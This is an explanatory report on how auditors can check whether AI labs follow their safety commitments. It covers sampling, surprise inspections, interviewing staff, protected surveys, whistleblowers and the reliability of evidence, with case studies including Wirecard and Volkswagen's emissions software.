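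The worked example is an enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures. It stores 1,800 cylinders of uranium in three groups, and inspectors measure 137 of them. The country is hardest to catch if it takes about 80 per cent of the material it needs from the enriched cylinders and the rest from the depleted ones. Inspectors then have an 11.2 per cent chance of noticing. Most of that chance comes from the enriched group, where the country can take that 80 per cent by almost emptying a single cylinder. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders in that group, so they have an 8.8 per cent chance of choosing the right one.

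A lab could skip one important test, which a sample would probably miss, or slightly weaken the settings on every run, which a reviewer might not recognise. It could also spread its deviations across teams or types of test that the auditor samples separately. An auditor who claims a 95 per cent detection probability should therefore say which pattern of deviations the figure assumes, and give the probability for the pattern that would be hardest to find.

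### Announced and unannounced checks

Auditors can randomise when they check as well as what they check. Suppose an auditor inspects a lab's live monitoring in 3 months of the year, and the lab switches a monitor off for one month. If the auditor chooses the months at random and keeps them secret, the chance of inspecting in the month when the monitor is off is 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. If the lab knows the dates, it can switch the monitor off in one of the other nine months, and the chance is close to zero.

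A fixed number of visits can also let the lab predict when it won't be inspected. If it knows that the auditor makes three visits a year and the third comes in August, it can be sure there will be no more until January. Von Stengel's result about inducing legal behaviour also requires that some inspections remain. The auditor can avoid this problem by deciding at random each month, independently of earlier months, with a 25 per cent chance of a visit. The average is still three visits a year, and the lab can't use past visits to predict future ones, but about one year in 30 would have no visits.

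The clearest field evidence that advance notice matters comes from food inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video calls scheduled in advance, while it continued to make surprise visits to most other food businesses. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not, using inspections from 2018 to 2022.

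An inspector may see less on a video call, so Makofske looked separately at five violations that both kinds of inspection test for, such as food at the wrong temperature or cleaning solution at the wrong strength. The scheduled video inspections found 53 per cent fewer of these, relative to earlier levels and to surprise inspections elsewhere at the same time. The drop disappeared when surprise visits resumed. Kitchen staff did the tests themselves during the calls, so some of the drop could reflect what they chose to show the inspector. But the reversal fits Makofske's explanation that staff fixed problems just before the call.

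Predictable inspections also seem to have led some kitchens to make less effort to comply between visits. Across all types of violation, the scheduled inspections found 39 per cent fewer than before the change, but the first surprise visits afterwards found 25 per cent more.

Two other studies support this. Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, examined Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls where inspectors often check several food businesses in one trip. Inspectors found more violations at a business when they visited it first, before its staff could hear that they were in the building, and the difference came from problems that staff can fix quickly. According to Makofske's summary, Zou (2021) studied places where US authorities measured air pollution only every sixth day, and found that satellite readings of pollution were 1.6 per cent lower on measurement days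 than on other days.

The only large randomised trial found no such effect. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected an inspection in the two days before it. At the 12 hospitals assigned to unannounced inspections, the inspectors arrived about three months early. Across 16,202 measurements, they found problems in 4.0 per cent at these hospitals and 3.5 per cent at the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval rules out the five-point difference the trial was designed to detect, but it allows a difference of up to 2.5 points, which would be large next to a base rate of 3.5 per cent.

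The hospitals had little reason to prepare for inspectors, because taking part was voluntary for most of them, the results stayed private, and nothing in the trial could affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected an inspection may have chosen not to prepare. In Maricopa County, by contrast, violations appeared online and a business could lose its permit over them.

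A smaller study of Dutch nursing homes, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), also found that unannounced visits did not reveal more or different risks than announced ones, though they gave inspectors a better view of the care that residents received. However, the announced visits came second, so both the homes and the inspectors had a chance to learn from the first. The study's literature search found only three relevant articles.

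The results are compatible if surprise matters mainly when a violation is damaging to admit and quick to fix. Some violations at AI labs meet both conditions. Staff could turn a monitor back on, tighten an agent's permissions or clear a backlog of unread alerts the day before a visit. They cannot run a missed pre-release test after the release, so advance notice would help them hide that violation only if they were willing to forge a record. Unannounced checks are therefore most useful for controls that are supposed to run continuously. For past decisions, the auditor can announce the visit but should keep the choice of records secret until arrival, then request them immediately.

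Ehlers and colleagues saw no sign that surprise visits to Danish hospitals were more inconvenient than announced ones. In Dutch nursing homes, Klerks and colleagues found that unannounced visits reduced the burden of regulation, perhaps because nobody spends weeks preparing for them.

Unannounced inspections are harder to arrange where access is difficult. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally inspects American drug factories without warning but may give foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *In the Spotlight*. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) reported that the agency had avoided surprise visits abroad because transport in remote areas was unreliable and some economic zones required inspectors to have an escort. Even so, by May 2024 a pilot programme had carried out 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced,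 and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). The FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand the practice to other countries.

An AI lab would also need to let the auditor in safely. Charnock and colleagues point out that it may have to vet the visitors, give them secure laptops, supervise them, free up staff at short notice and perhaps pause or modify a large training run. They expect labs to be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily. A lab could do much of this work before it knows the date of a visit, for example by approving a group of auditors and preparing their equipment at the start of the year. The auditors could then arrive on any day, and the lab would have little time to prepare further.

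## Can interviews and staff reports reveal what records hide?

A lab's records may show that a safety test ran two days after a release, but not who knew or whether anyone objected. The staff involved may remember. An auditor can interview them, survey them in a way that hides individual answers, or rely on someone to come forward. All of these methods depend on people who may have good reasons to stay quiet, and whose managers may have told them what to say.

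### Judging honesty from behaviour

People are poor at recognising lies from the way someone speaks and behaves. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges typically watched or listened to a stranger briefly and decided, without training or equipment, whether the person was telling the truth. Half the statements were usually lies, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The judges averaged 54 per cent, recognising 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths.

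For an auditor, that would mean catching 47 per cent of lies and mistaking 39 per cent of true statements for lies. If 20 per cent of the staff were lying, someone the auditor believed would still have an 18 per cent chance of being a liar.

In 20 comparisons in which experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts were no better at detecting lies. Researchers counted police officers, judges and auditors among the experts. People who watched video without sound were right only about half the time, so watching someone's face or hands seems to be useless. People with a strong motive to be believed also looked less honest on video, whether or not they were lying, so an engineer who looks nervous may only be afraid that the auditor won't believe her.

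Auditors might do better with material from their own field. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, tested 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged four excerpts in which a chief executive answered analysts' questions about quarterly results. The excerpts came from ten companies, five of which later restated those results in connection with fraud, a regulatory investigation or a class-action lawsuit. Before judging, half the auditors read that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception.

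| Auditors | Correct on fraud companies | Correct on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 43% | 83% |
| With the instruction | 70% | 72% |

Without the instruction, the auditors did no better than chance on the fraud companies. Hobson and colleagues argue that auditors explain away warning signs because they learn over their careers to avoid false accusations, which take up time and lose them clients. The instruction seems to have made them more willing to act on what they noticed.

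The improvement may be smaller in practice because the researchers chose eight of the ten companies so that the executive's voice showed a lot of this discomfort in the fraud cases and little in the honest ones. The instruction therefore directed auditors to a cue that was unusually informative in this sample. It may also have raised false alarms. Auditors judged 72 per cent of honest companies correctly with the instruction and 83 per cent without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 companies were fraudulent, uninstructed auditors would flag 43 frauds and 153 honest companies, while instructed auditors would flag 70 and 252. In both cases, only about 22 per cent of the flagged companies would be fraudulent.

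### Testing an account against known facts

An interviewer who already has some facts can check a person's account against them instead of trying to read the person's behaviour. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer first asks for a full account without revealing those facts. The interviewer then asks specific questions that give the person a chance to mention or deny them, and discloses the evidence only near the end. Someone with something to hide tends to leave out or deny incriminating details, while an honest person usually has no reason to avoid them. If the interviewer shows the evidence first, a liar can build a story around it.

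The psychologist Maria Hartwig and her colleagues tested this method in Sweden with 82 police trainees, half of whom received about three hours of training in it. Each trainee read a short case file and then interviewed one volunteer, who either had or had not carried out a mock theft. The trained interviewers correctly judged 85.4 per cent of the volunteers, compared with 56.1 per cent for the untrained ones. The trained interviewers were about equally good at recognising liars and truth-tellers. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference came from how they used it. Only 41 interviewers were trained, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 93 per cent.

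Later research supports the method, though mostly by measuring how often suspects contradict the evidence rather than how accurately interviewers judge them. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty people contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than early. They warned that the size of some effects may be unreliable, because smaller studies showed signs of bias. More contradictions do not guarantee more correct judgements, but Luke, Hartwig and Joseph (2016), in *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence technique*, reported that training also improved the accuracy of American law enforcement officers.

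*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviewed methods for detecting spoken lies. It judged the most promising method that people can apply themselves to be looking for contradictions between an interviewee's account and other evidence. This requires reliable evidence from another source. Innocent people also sometimes contradict the evidence, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of a lie. Most of the experiments used mock crimes and volunteers with little to lose. Lab employees, by contrast, may have had months to prepare, and may be trying to remember one meeting among hundreds.

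The evidence an interviewer presents also has to be accurate. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research linking false evidence to false confessions. An auditor who misreads a computing log could persuade an uncertain engineer that a test was late when it wasn't.

### Three accounts of one release

Suppose a lab released a model on 12 March and reported that it had finished the biology tests on the final version before the release. The auditor has found only one biology test of that version in the computing records, and it began on 14 March. She separately interviews the release manager, a member of the internal safety group and the engineer who ran the tests, all on the same morning so that they have little chance to compare accounts.

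Each person first describes how the release came about. The auditor then asks all three the same questions and shows them the log only after they have answered.

| Question | Release manager | Safety reviewer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the biology results arrive? | Before the meeting on 11 March | At the meeting, on a slide | "Around the release" |
| Which version did they cover? | The final one | Assumed it was the final one | Is not sure |
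| How did the score get onto the slide? | The engineer emailed it | Does not know | The manager copied it from an older report |
| Why did a test start on 14 March? | It was a routine repeat | Had not heard of it | It was the first test of the final version |

The question about the slide is useful because few people would think to prepare for it. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other less than truthful pairs did, but only on questions they had not anticipated. Staff can rehearse the main story, so agreement on it is weak evidence. Asking again a week later may not help either. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier research found liars were no less consistent than truth-tellers across repeated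 interviews, probably because they repeated their story.

The auditor should reveal the log in steps. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that moving from vague statements about the evidence to specific ones works best for separating liars from truth-tellers. She might first mention that some testing seems to have continued after the meeting, and only later show the job number and start time. The manager then has several chances to mention the later test before he knows how much evidence she has.

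The reviewer's answers are consistent with those of an honest person who saw a misleading slide. The manager and the engineer contradict each other, but the auditor can check both accounts without deciding who seems more trustworthy. If the test on 14 March was a repeat, an earlier run on the final version should have left a job record, perhaps under a different name. If the engineer is right, the score on the slide should match the older report, and the slide's editing history may show who entered it.

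The auditor now knows from the interviews which records to request, and those records can settle the question. If all three interviewees had agreed in advance to call the test a routine repeat, their answers alone would not have revealed that it was late. She would still have needed to look for the first run.

### Why staff stay silent

The engineer in this example was willing to contradict her manager, but many employees would not be. Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to withhold or alter information because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think nothing will change. Loyalty can have the same effect when a whole team benefits from a launch. Staff may also worry that speaking to a reviewer would break a confidentiality agreement, or that a written record of what they knew would make the company liable for negligence.

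Employees of AI labs often own shares in the company, which adds to this pressure. Someone with shares worth $2 million would lose $300,000 if a scandal reduced their value by 15 per cent. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from these terms. But an employee who believed the threat still had a strong reason to keep quiet.

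The way a lab arranges an interview can also discourage honesty. If a manager is in the room, the employee has to criticise the release in front of someone who may decide their next promotion. A company lawyer may attend for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but represents the company, not the employee. The auditor should therefore choose the interviewees and speak to them alone. The lab can help by stating in writing that its confidentiality agreements do not prevent staff from answering.

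Leaving names out of the report isn't enough to keep staff anonymous. If the auditor interviews two people and then asks for a particular slide, the manager can easily guess who mentioned it. Interviewing 20 people and requesting the same documents for a dozen releases makes guessing much harder. Charnock and colleagues also suggest questionnaires and messaging channels for evaluators who work inside a lab, which would let staff raise a concern without a formal interview.

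### Surveys that protect the respondent

An ordinary anonymous survey works only if staff believe nobody can trace their answers. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects staff even if their answers are traced. Each respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, to select one of two opposite statements: "I have seen a required test skipped" or "I have not seen a required test skipped". They answer "true" or "false" without revealing which statement they got, so a "true" doesn't show what they have seen.

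If c is the chance of getting the first statement and y is the share of people who answer "true", then

estimated share who have seen a skipped test = (y − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1).

Suppose c is 75 per cent and 60 of 200 employees answer "true". The estimate is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 10 per cent. The protection raises the margin of error to about 13 percentage points, from about 4 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Randomised response would need more than nine times as many people to match the direct question's precision, which is a serious problem at a lab where only a few dozen staff work on evaluations.

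The method also relies on people following the instructions. Someone who has seen nothing wrong may be reluctant to give an answer that looks like an accusation, even when the spinner requires it. Hard garbling avoids this problem by letting a computer add the noise. Respondents answer the question directly, and the software changes a known share of "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. If that share is g and the share of recorded "yes" answers is y, then

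estimated share who really answered "yes" = (y − g) / (1 − g).

If the computer changes 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes" and 28 per cent of the final answers are "yes", the estimate is again 10 per cent. Only about 36 per cent of the people recorded as "yes" gave that answer, so a manager who obtained the data would have little basis for punishing any of them.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues tested this method in phone surveys of workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. They randomly varied how the survey asked about harassment by managers. The hard garbling rates below are calculated from the increases they report, after removing the answers that the computer changed.

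| Type of harassment | Direct question | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 7% |

The differences suggest that most workers who had experienced physical or sexual harassment did not report it when asked directly. The researchers had no independent measure of the true rates, so some workers may have stayed silent even with this protection. Staff at an AI lab might trust the method less, because they know how easily software can keep a copy of the original answers. An outside organisation would probably have to run the survey and publish the code.

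Such a survey can show that a problem is common, but it is poor evidence about a particular event. If 10 per cent of staff say they have seen a skipped test, they may have seen 20 different tests or all have seen the same one. Asking about one release doesn't help much if only eight people know what happened. If all eight answer "no" and each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being garbled into a "yes", there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one "yes" is recorded. The auditor could use a high overall rate to justify a larger sample of releases, then look for specific cases in the records.

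### Tips, protection and rewards

A tip from someone with inside knowledge can identify the release, the date and the people involved. Tips expose more known workplace frauds than any other method. At a lab, a tip might be the only sign that nobody ran a particular test.

California's SB 53 protects lab employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A report that a large developer deviated from its framework can therefore be protected. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

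A product engineer who noticed a missing test might not count as a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. SB 53 does not list journalists as recipients of protected disclosures, so the anonymous OpenAI employee who spoke to a newsletter about earlier incidents probably could not have relied on it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect contractors and prevent companies from using contracts to remove these rights.

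SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. An internal channel can work quickly and lets staff discuss confidential details. It is least useful when the whole leadership is involved in the concealment, because reports then go to the people responsible. An auditor can ask how many reports the channel received and what the company did about each one. If there have been no reports in a year, staff may have had no concerns, or they may not have trusted the channel.

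Money seems to encourage reporting. Rewards may explain why employees expose a larger share of known frauds in US healthcare than in other industries, but the industries also differ in other ways. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared US courts instead, and found that stronger financial incentives led to more whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against the government. The share of lawsuits that ended in a settlement also rose, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly baseless.

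Proposed AI bounties would work similarly. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, proposed paying people who report illegal AI chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine. If Illinois applied those percentages to the fines under its AI safety law, an employee who reported a first violation would receive at most $300,000. That would only cover the loss on the employee's $2 million of shares in the earlier example, with nothing left for the risk to their career. A bounty large enough to matter would probably need a fixed minimum or higher fines.

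Larger rewards could also attract more false reports. Some would come from people with a grudge, but honest mistakes may be more common. An engineer who can't find a test result may conclude that nobody ran the test, when another team has stored the result elsewhere. Several reports may repeat the same rumour. The auditor should ask what each person saw and what they heard from others, then look for a detail that a record could confirm, such as a job number. An unconfirmed tip can justify more checks, but it should not count as a finding.

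### Do large secrets leak?

If enough people know about a deviation, it may seem certain that one of them will eventually reveal it. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His model treats each person who knows a secret as having a small, independent chance of exposing it, deliberately or by accident. In simplified form, if N people know the secret and each has a chance w of exposing it in a given year, then

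chance of exposure within t years = 1 − (1 − w)^(N × t).

Grimes estimated w, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, from three secrets that eventually came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Using the assumptions most favourable to secrecy, he arrived at about four in a million. At that rate, 2,500 people would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret for five years. His model supports his conclusion that conspiracies involving hundreds of thousands of scientists would soon fail. For the much smaller groups that might know about a deviation at a lab, it suggests that leaks would be very rare.

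But the estimate of w is weak. All three secrets came out, and excluding secrets that never did would tend to make w too high. Grimes also counted about 30,000 people as knowing about the NSA's surveillance, roughly the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew enough to expose it, the estimate from that case would be about 100 times too low. Critics noticed that some of his original curves showed the chance that a secret had already leaked falling over time, which is impossible, and he later published a correction.

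The table shows how much the result depends on w. It gives the chance of a leak within one year, using Grimes' lowest estimate and an invented rate of 1 per cent per person.

| People who know | w = 4 in a million | w = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 99% |

Nobody has measured w for AI labs, and it probably varies a great deal. A researcher who thinks a skipped test could endanger the public is more likely to speak than one who considers it a formality. People's decisions to speak are also not independent. One public disclosure may encourage several colleagues to come forward, and a strict confidentiality agreement can silence a whole team.

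Far fewer people usually know a project's secret than work on the project. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the American public until 1945, largely because most of its workers did not know what they were making. Soviet spies did find out, but they had no reason to tell the public. At a lab, dozens of engineers may work on a release while only two or three know that a test result came from the wrong version. An auditor would therefore need to find out how many people could recognise such an error and whether they have a safe way to report it.

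## Which evidence is hardest for a lab to falsify?

An auditor who receives a tip about a late test will look for a record that confirms it. Staff can falsify records as well as lie in interviews, but some records are much harder to fake than others, and an auditor can often tell which by finding out how each was created.

### What makes a record hard to forge

In the earlier example, the lab released a model on 12 March. A slide showed a biology score before the launch, but the lab's computing records showed that the test began on 14 March. The auditor might also have an invoice from the cloud company that rents chips to the lab, listing the same job with the same start time.

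The auditor should ask who created each item and who could have changed it since. The release manager made the slide and wanted the launch to go ahead. Anyone with access to the presentation could have changed the score in seconds. The cloud company's billing system produced the invoice, and the lab's staff can't edit that system.

A record is also harder to falsify when someone outside the lab holds a copy. If someone at the lab altered its copy of a cloud company's invoice, an auditor could find the change by comparing it with the cloud company's copy. Fifty copies of an email on the lab's own mail server offer much less protection, because one administrator may be able to change them all.

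A record is also harder to falsify if it could no longer be changed by the time the lab expected an audit. For example, if the lab gave an outsider a copy in March, it cannot rewrite that copy in response to a question an auditor asks in October. This protection will weaken as audits become routine, because staff will know from the start that an auditor may read what they write.

Finally, the auditor should consider how much else a forger would have to change. To move the test from 14 March to 11 March, someone would have to alter the job list, the dates on the output files, the engineers' messages and probably several automatic alerts. If a forger overlooks each of k related records with probability m, and the auditor checks them all, then

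chance of finding at least one contradiction = 1 − (1 − m)^k.

If a lab has to falsify eight related records and has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking each one, an auditor who checks all eight has a 57 per cent chance of finding a contradiction. The chance would be lower if one person could change all eight with a single script, so auditors should choose records from systems that different people run.

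### The ranking in auditing standards

International auditing standards include a rough ranking of evidence by reliability. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes these standards, and countries adopt them, sometimes with local changes. New Zealand's current version, the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), contains five generalisations about reliability. The last column of the table applies them to an AI lab.

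| Usually more reliable | Usually less reliable | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from an independent outside source | Evidence from the company | The cloud company's list of jobs, compared with the lab's |
| Internal records made under effective controls | Internal records made without them | A log that few people can edit, compared with a shared spreadsheet |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence obtained indirectly or by inference | Watching a monitor raise an alert, compared with asking whether it works |
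| Documents | Oral statements | Minutes written at the time, compared with someone's memory of the meeting |
| Originals | Copies and converted documents | The raw output file, compared with a screenshot |

These comparisons can conflict. If an employee of the cloud company tells the auditor over the phone that a job ran on 14 March, her statement is stronger than the lab's log because she is independent of the lab, but weaker because it is oral. The auditor could resolve this by asking her for the written record.

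The External Reporting Board warns that the generalisations have important exceptions. An outside source may not know the facts, or the company may be able to influence what the source provides. The board also cautions that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Twenty internal documents that all take their figure from the manager's slide are no better evidence than the slide.

Electronic records can also disappear, so the standard suggests that auditors ask a company to keep information it would otherwise delete. At a lab, the auditor should make that request at the start of the audit, especially for chat messages that the system deletes automatically after a few months.

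The ranking may soon change. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until 15 December 2026, would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board aims to finish these revisions by the end of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). It plans to complete a separate revision of the standard on outside confirmations in early 2028.

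### When outside confirmations are false

A confirmation is a written reply that an auditor gets directly from a third party, such as the company's bank. Two of Europe's largest frauds depended on false confirmations, although this kind of evidence should rank highly because it is independent, written and doesn't pass through the company.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash did not exist. Citadelle, a Singapore company, had earlier claimed to hold some of Wirecard's supposed cash in trust. *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports the prosecution's account of Citadelle's first letters to Wirecard's auditor, EY. In February 2016, EY asked Citadelle to confirm the balances it held. Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, sent Citadelle's director draft wording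 for the reply. The director put it on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY on 29 March.

EY asked an outside company a question and received a direct written answer, but an executive of the company EY was auditing had drafted it. The outside company's director issued 13 false letters between 2016 and 2018, covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2026, and he said he would appeal.

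A director of another Singapore company signed seven similar letters. He admitted that he had done so at the request of Citadelle's director and had not checked the bank balance, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024). Citadelle's director was therefore behind both companies' letters, which might have looked like independent confirmations. The second director could sign his letters without knowing that the figures were false.

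*EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that the scheme nearly failed at the start. Citadelle's director almost revealed the truth that March because the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had not coordinated their accounts, and Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain what he had said. The forgers struggled to keep their stories consistent even with a cooperative outsider, but such contradictions help an auditor only if the auditor pursues them.

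Wirecard's auditor, EY, would have gotten better evidence from the bank that supposedly held the company's money than from the trustee. Kahn (2020) reports in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee to verify funds at Singapore's OCBC Bank. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. In 2019, Wirecard said it had moved the money to the Philippines. According to ABS-CBN's *Wirecard slumps 40 percent as search for missing billions turns to Philippines*, the Philippine bank BDO said that the document claiming Wirecard had an account there was falsified and carried forged signatures.

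EY responded that even the most robust audit may not uncover such an elaborate fraud. That is true of some frauds, but a direct request to OCBC would probably have exposed this one years earlier. The courts have not settled who at Wirecard was responsible. Former chief executive Markus Braun says he was a victim, and his trial had entered its fourth year without a verdict by April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026).

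At Parmalat, an Italian food company, auditors accepted a confirmation that a subsidiary held €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The account did not exist and the confirmation was forged, according to the SEC's complaint in *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*. Kahn reports that Parmalat had told its auditors to send confirmation requests for an account to an address that really belonged to one of its lawyers. An auditor who relies on the company for contact details may never reach the outside source.

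Brian Fox, a former accountant whom Kahn interviewed, said auditors very rarely check whether the person who replies is authorized to reply. Fox has an interest in the problem because he founded a company that sells electronic confirmations, but the advice is sound. His company's network helped expose a $215 million fraud at the broker Peregrine Financial. He also said some dishonest executives had deliberately chosen obscure foreign banks outside the network.

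An auditor of an AI lab could face similar problems when asking a cloud company or an outside evaluator to confirm a test. The auditor should find the contact details independently, ask for the underlying record as well as a letter, and check what the source could have observed. An evaluator who received only a summary of the results can confirm only that the summary exists. The auditor should also consider the source's business ties to the lab. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, supply computing to AI labs they have invested in.

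### Measurements that bypass the paperwork

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years without anyone having to forge a laboratory report. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars contained software that detected when they were being tested and switched on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit.

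In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. Two of the cars also went through the standard laboratory cycle. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

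| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times over it on hilly rural roads |

The report does not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most of the same roads. The researchers had found no fault codes in any of the three cars. They started the road tests with warm engines, so the extra pollution from a cold engine could not explain the results.

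The results still depended on the road. Car B averaged six times the emissions limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it sometimes stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. A short test on one of those stretches could have missed the problem. The researchers stressed that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general.

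The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, 16 months after the report. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles, some from the 2009 model year. The official tests had therefore missed the software for about five years before anyone measured these cars' emissions on the road.

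Physical measurement also worked where the accounts had to balance. In Indonesia, the government gave villages grants of around $8,800 for local projects such as gravel roads, and each village had to account for all the money. A corrupt official could inflate a receipt or bill for unpaid labour, and the total would still match the grant.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 of these villages and had engineers estimate what each road should have cost. The engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random points on each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village, and asked workers about their wages and hours. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent.

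Some material always goes missing during construction, for example when sand blows off a truck. To avoid counting this as theft, Olken built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material and had engineers measure them the same way. After this adjustment, an average of 24 per cent of reported spending on the main items was missing. The figure was 20 per cent for materials and 27 per cent for unskilled labour. The labour estimate is probably less reliable because it depended on interviews and on assumptions about how fast people work.

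Before construction began, randomly chosen villages in Olken's study were told that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The usual chance was about 4 per cent. The warning reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20 per cent was still missing in those villages. Most of what the auditors found was procedural and would not have proved a crime. The engineers' survey could better measure the loss, partly because nobody told the villages about it until the surveyors arrived.

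Missing spending could still include waste or poor workmanship, so Olken's figure isn't a direct measure of theft. But it shows how an outsider can estimate the size of a gap without relying on the paperwork, as long as they also measure what an honest result would look like.

### Applying the tests to a lab's evidence

The table applies the same considerations to evidence an auditor might collect at an AI lab. The entries are judgements about a typical lab and would vary with a lab's systems and contracts.

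| Evidence | Who creates it | Who could alter it | Is there an independent copy? | Fixed before the audit was expected? | Cost of forging it consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | Policy staff | The lab | Yes, if someone archived the public version | Public versions, yes; internal drafts, perhaps not | High for archived versions, low for internal ones |
| Approval records | Managers and safety committees | People with editing rights | Rarely | Only if a system fixed the date | Low if few people took part |
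| Chat messages | Many employees | System administrators | Rarely | Often | High for a long discussion among many people |
| Code history | Engineers | Repository administrators | Sometimes, on engineers' computers | Usually | Fairly high, because later work builds on earlier work |
| Evaluation logs | Testing software | The team that runs the tests | Only if an outsider received one | Only if sealed at the time | Low for a summary, higher for full transcripts |
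| Cloud and power records | Cloud company or electricity supplier | The supplier | Yes, if the lab does not own the supplier | Usually | High, because an outsider would have to help |
| Re-run evaluations | Auditor | The lab, if it controls the model or machines | The auditor's results | No; the auditor creates them | High if the auditor can verify the model version |
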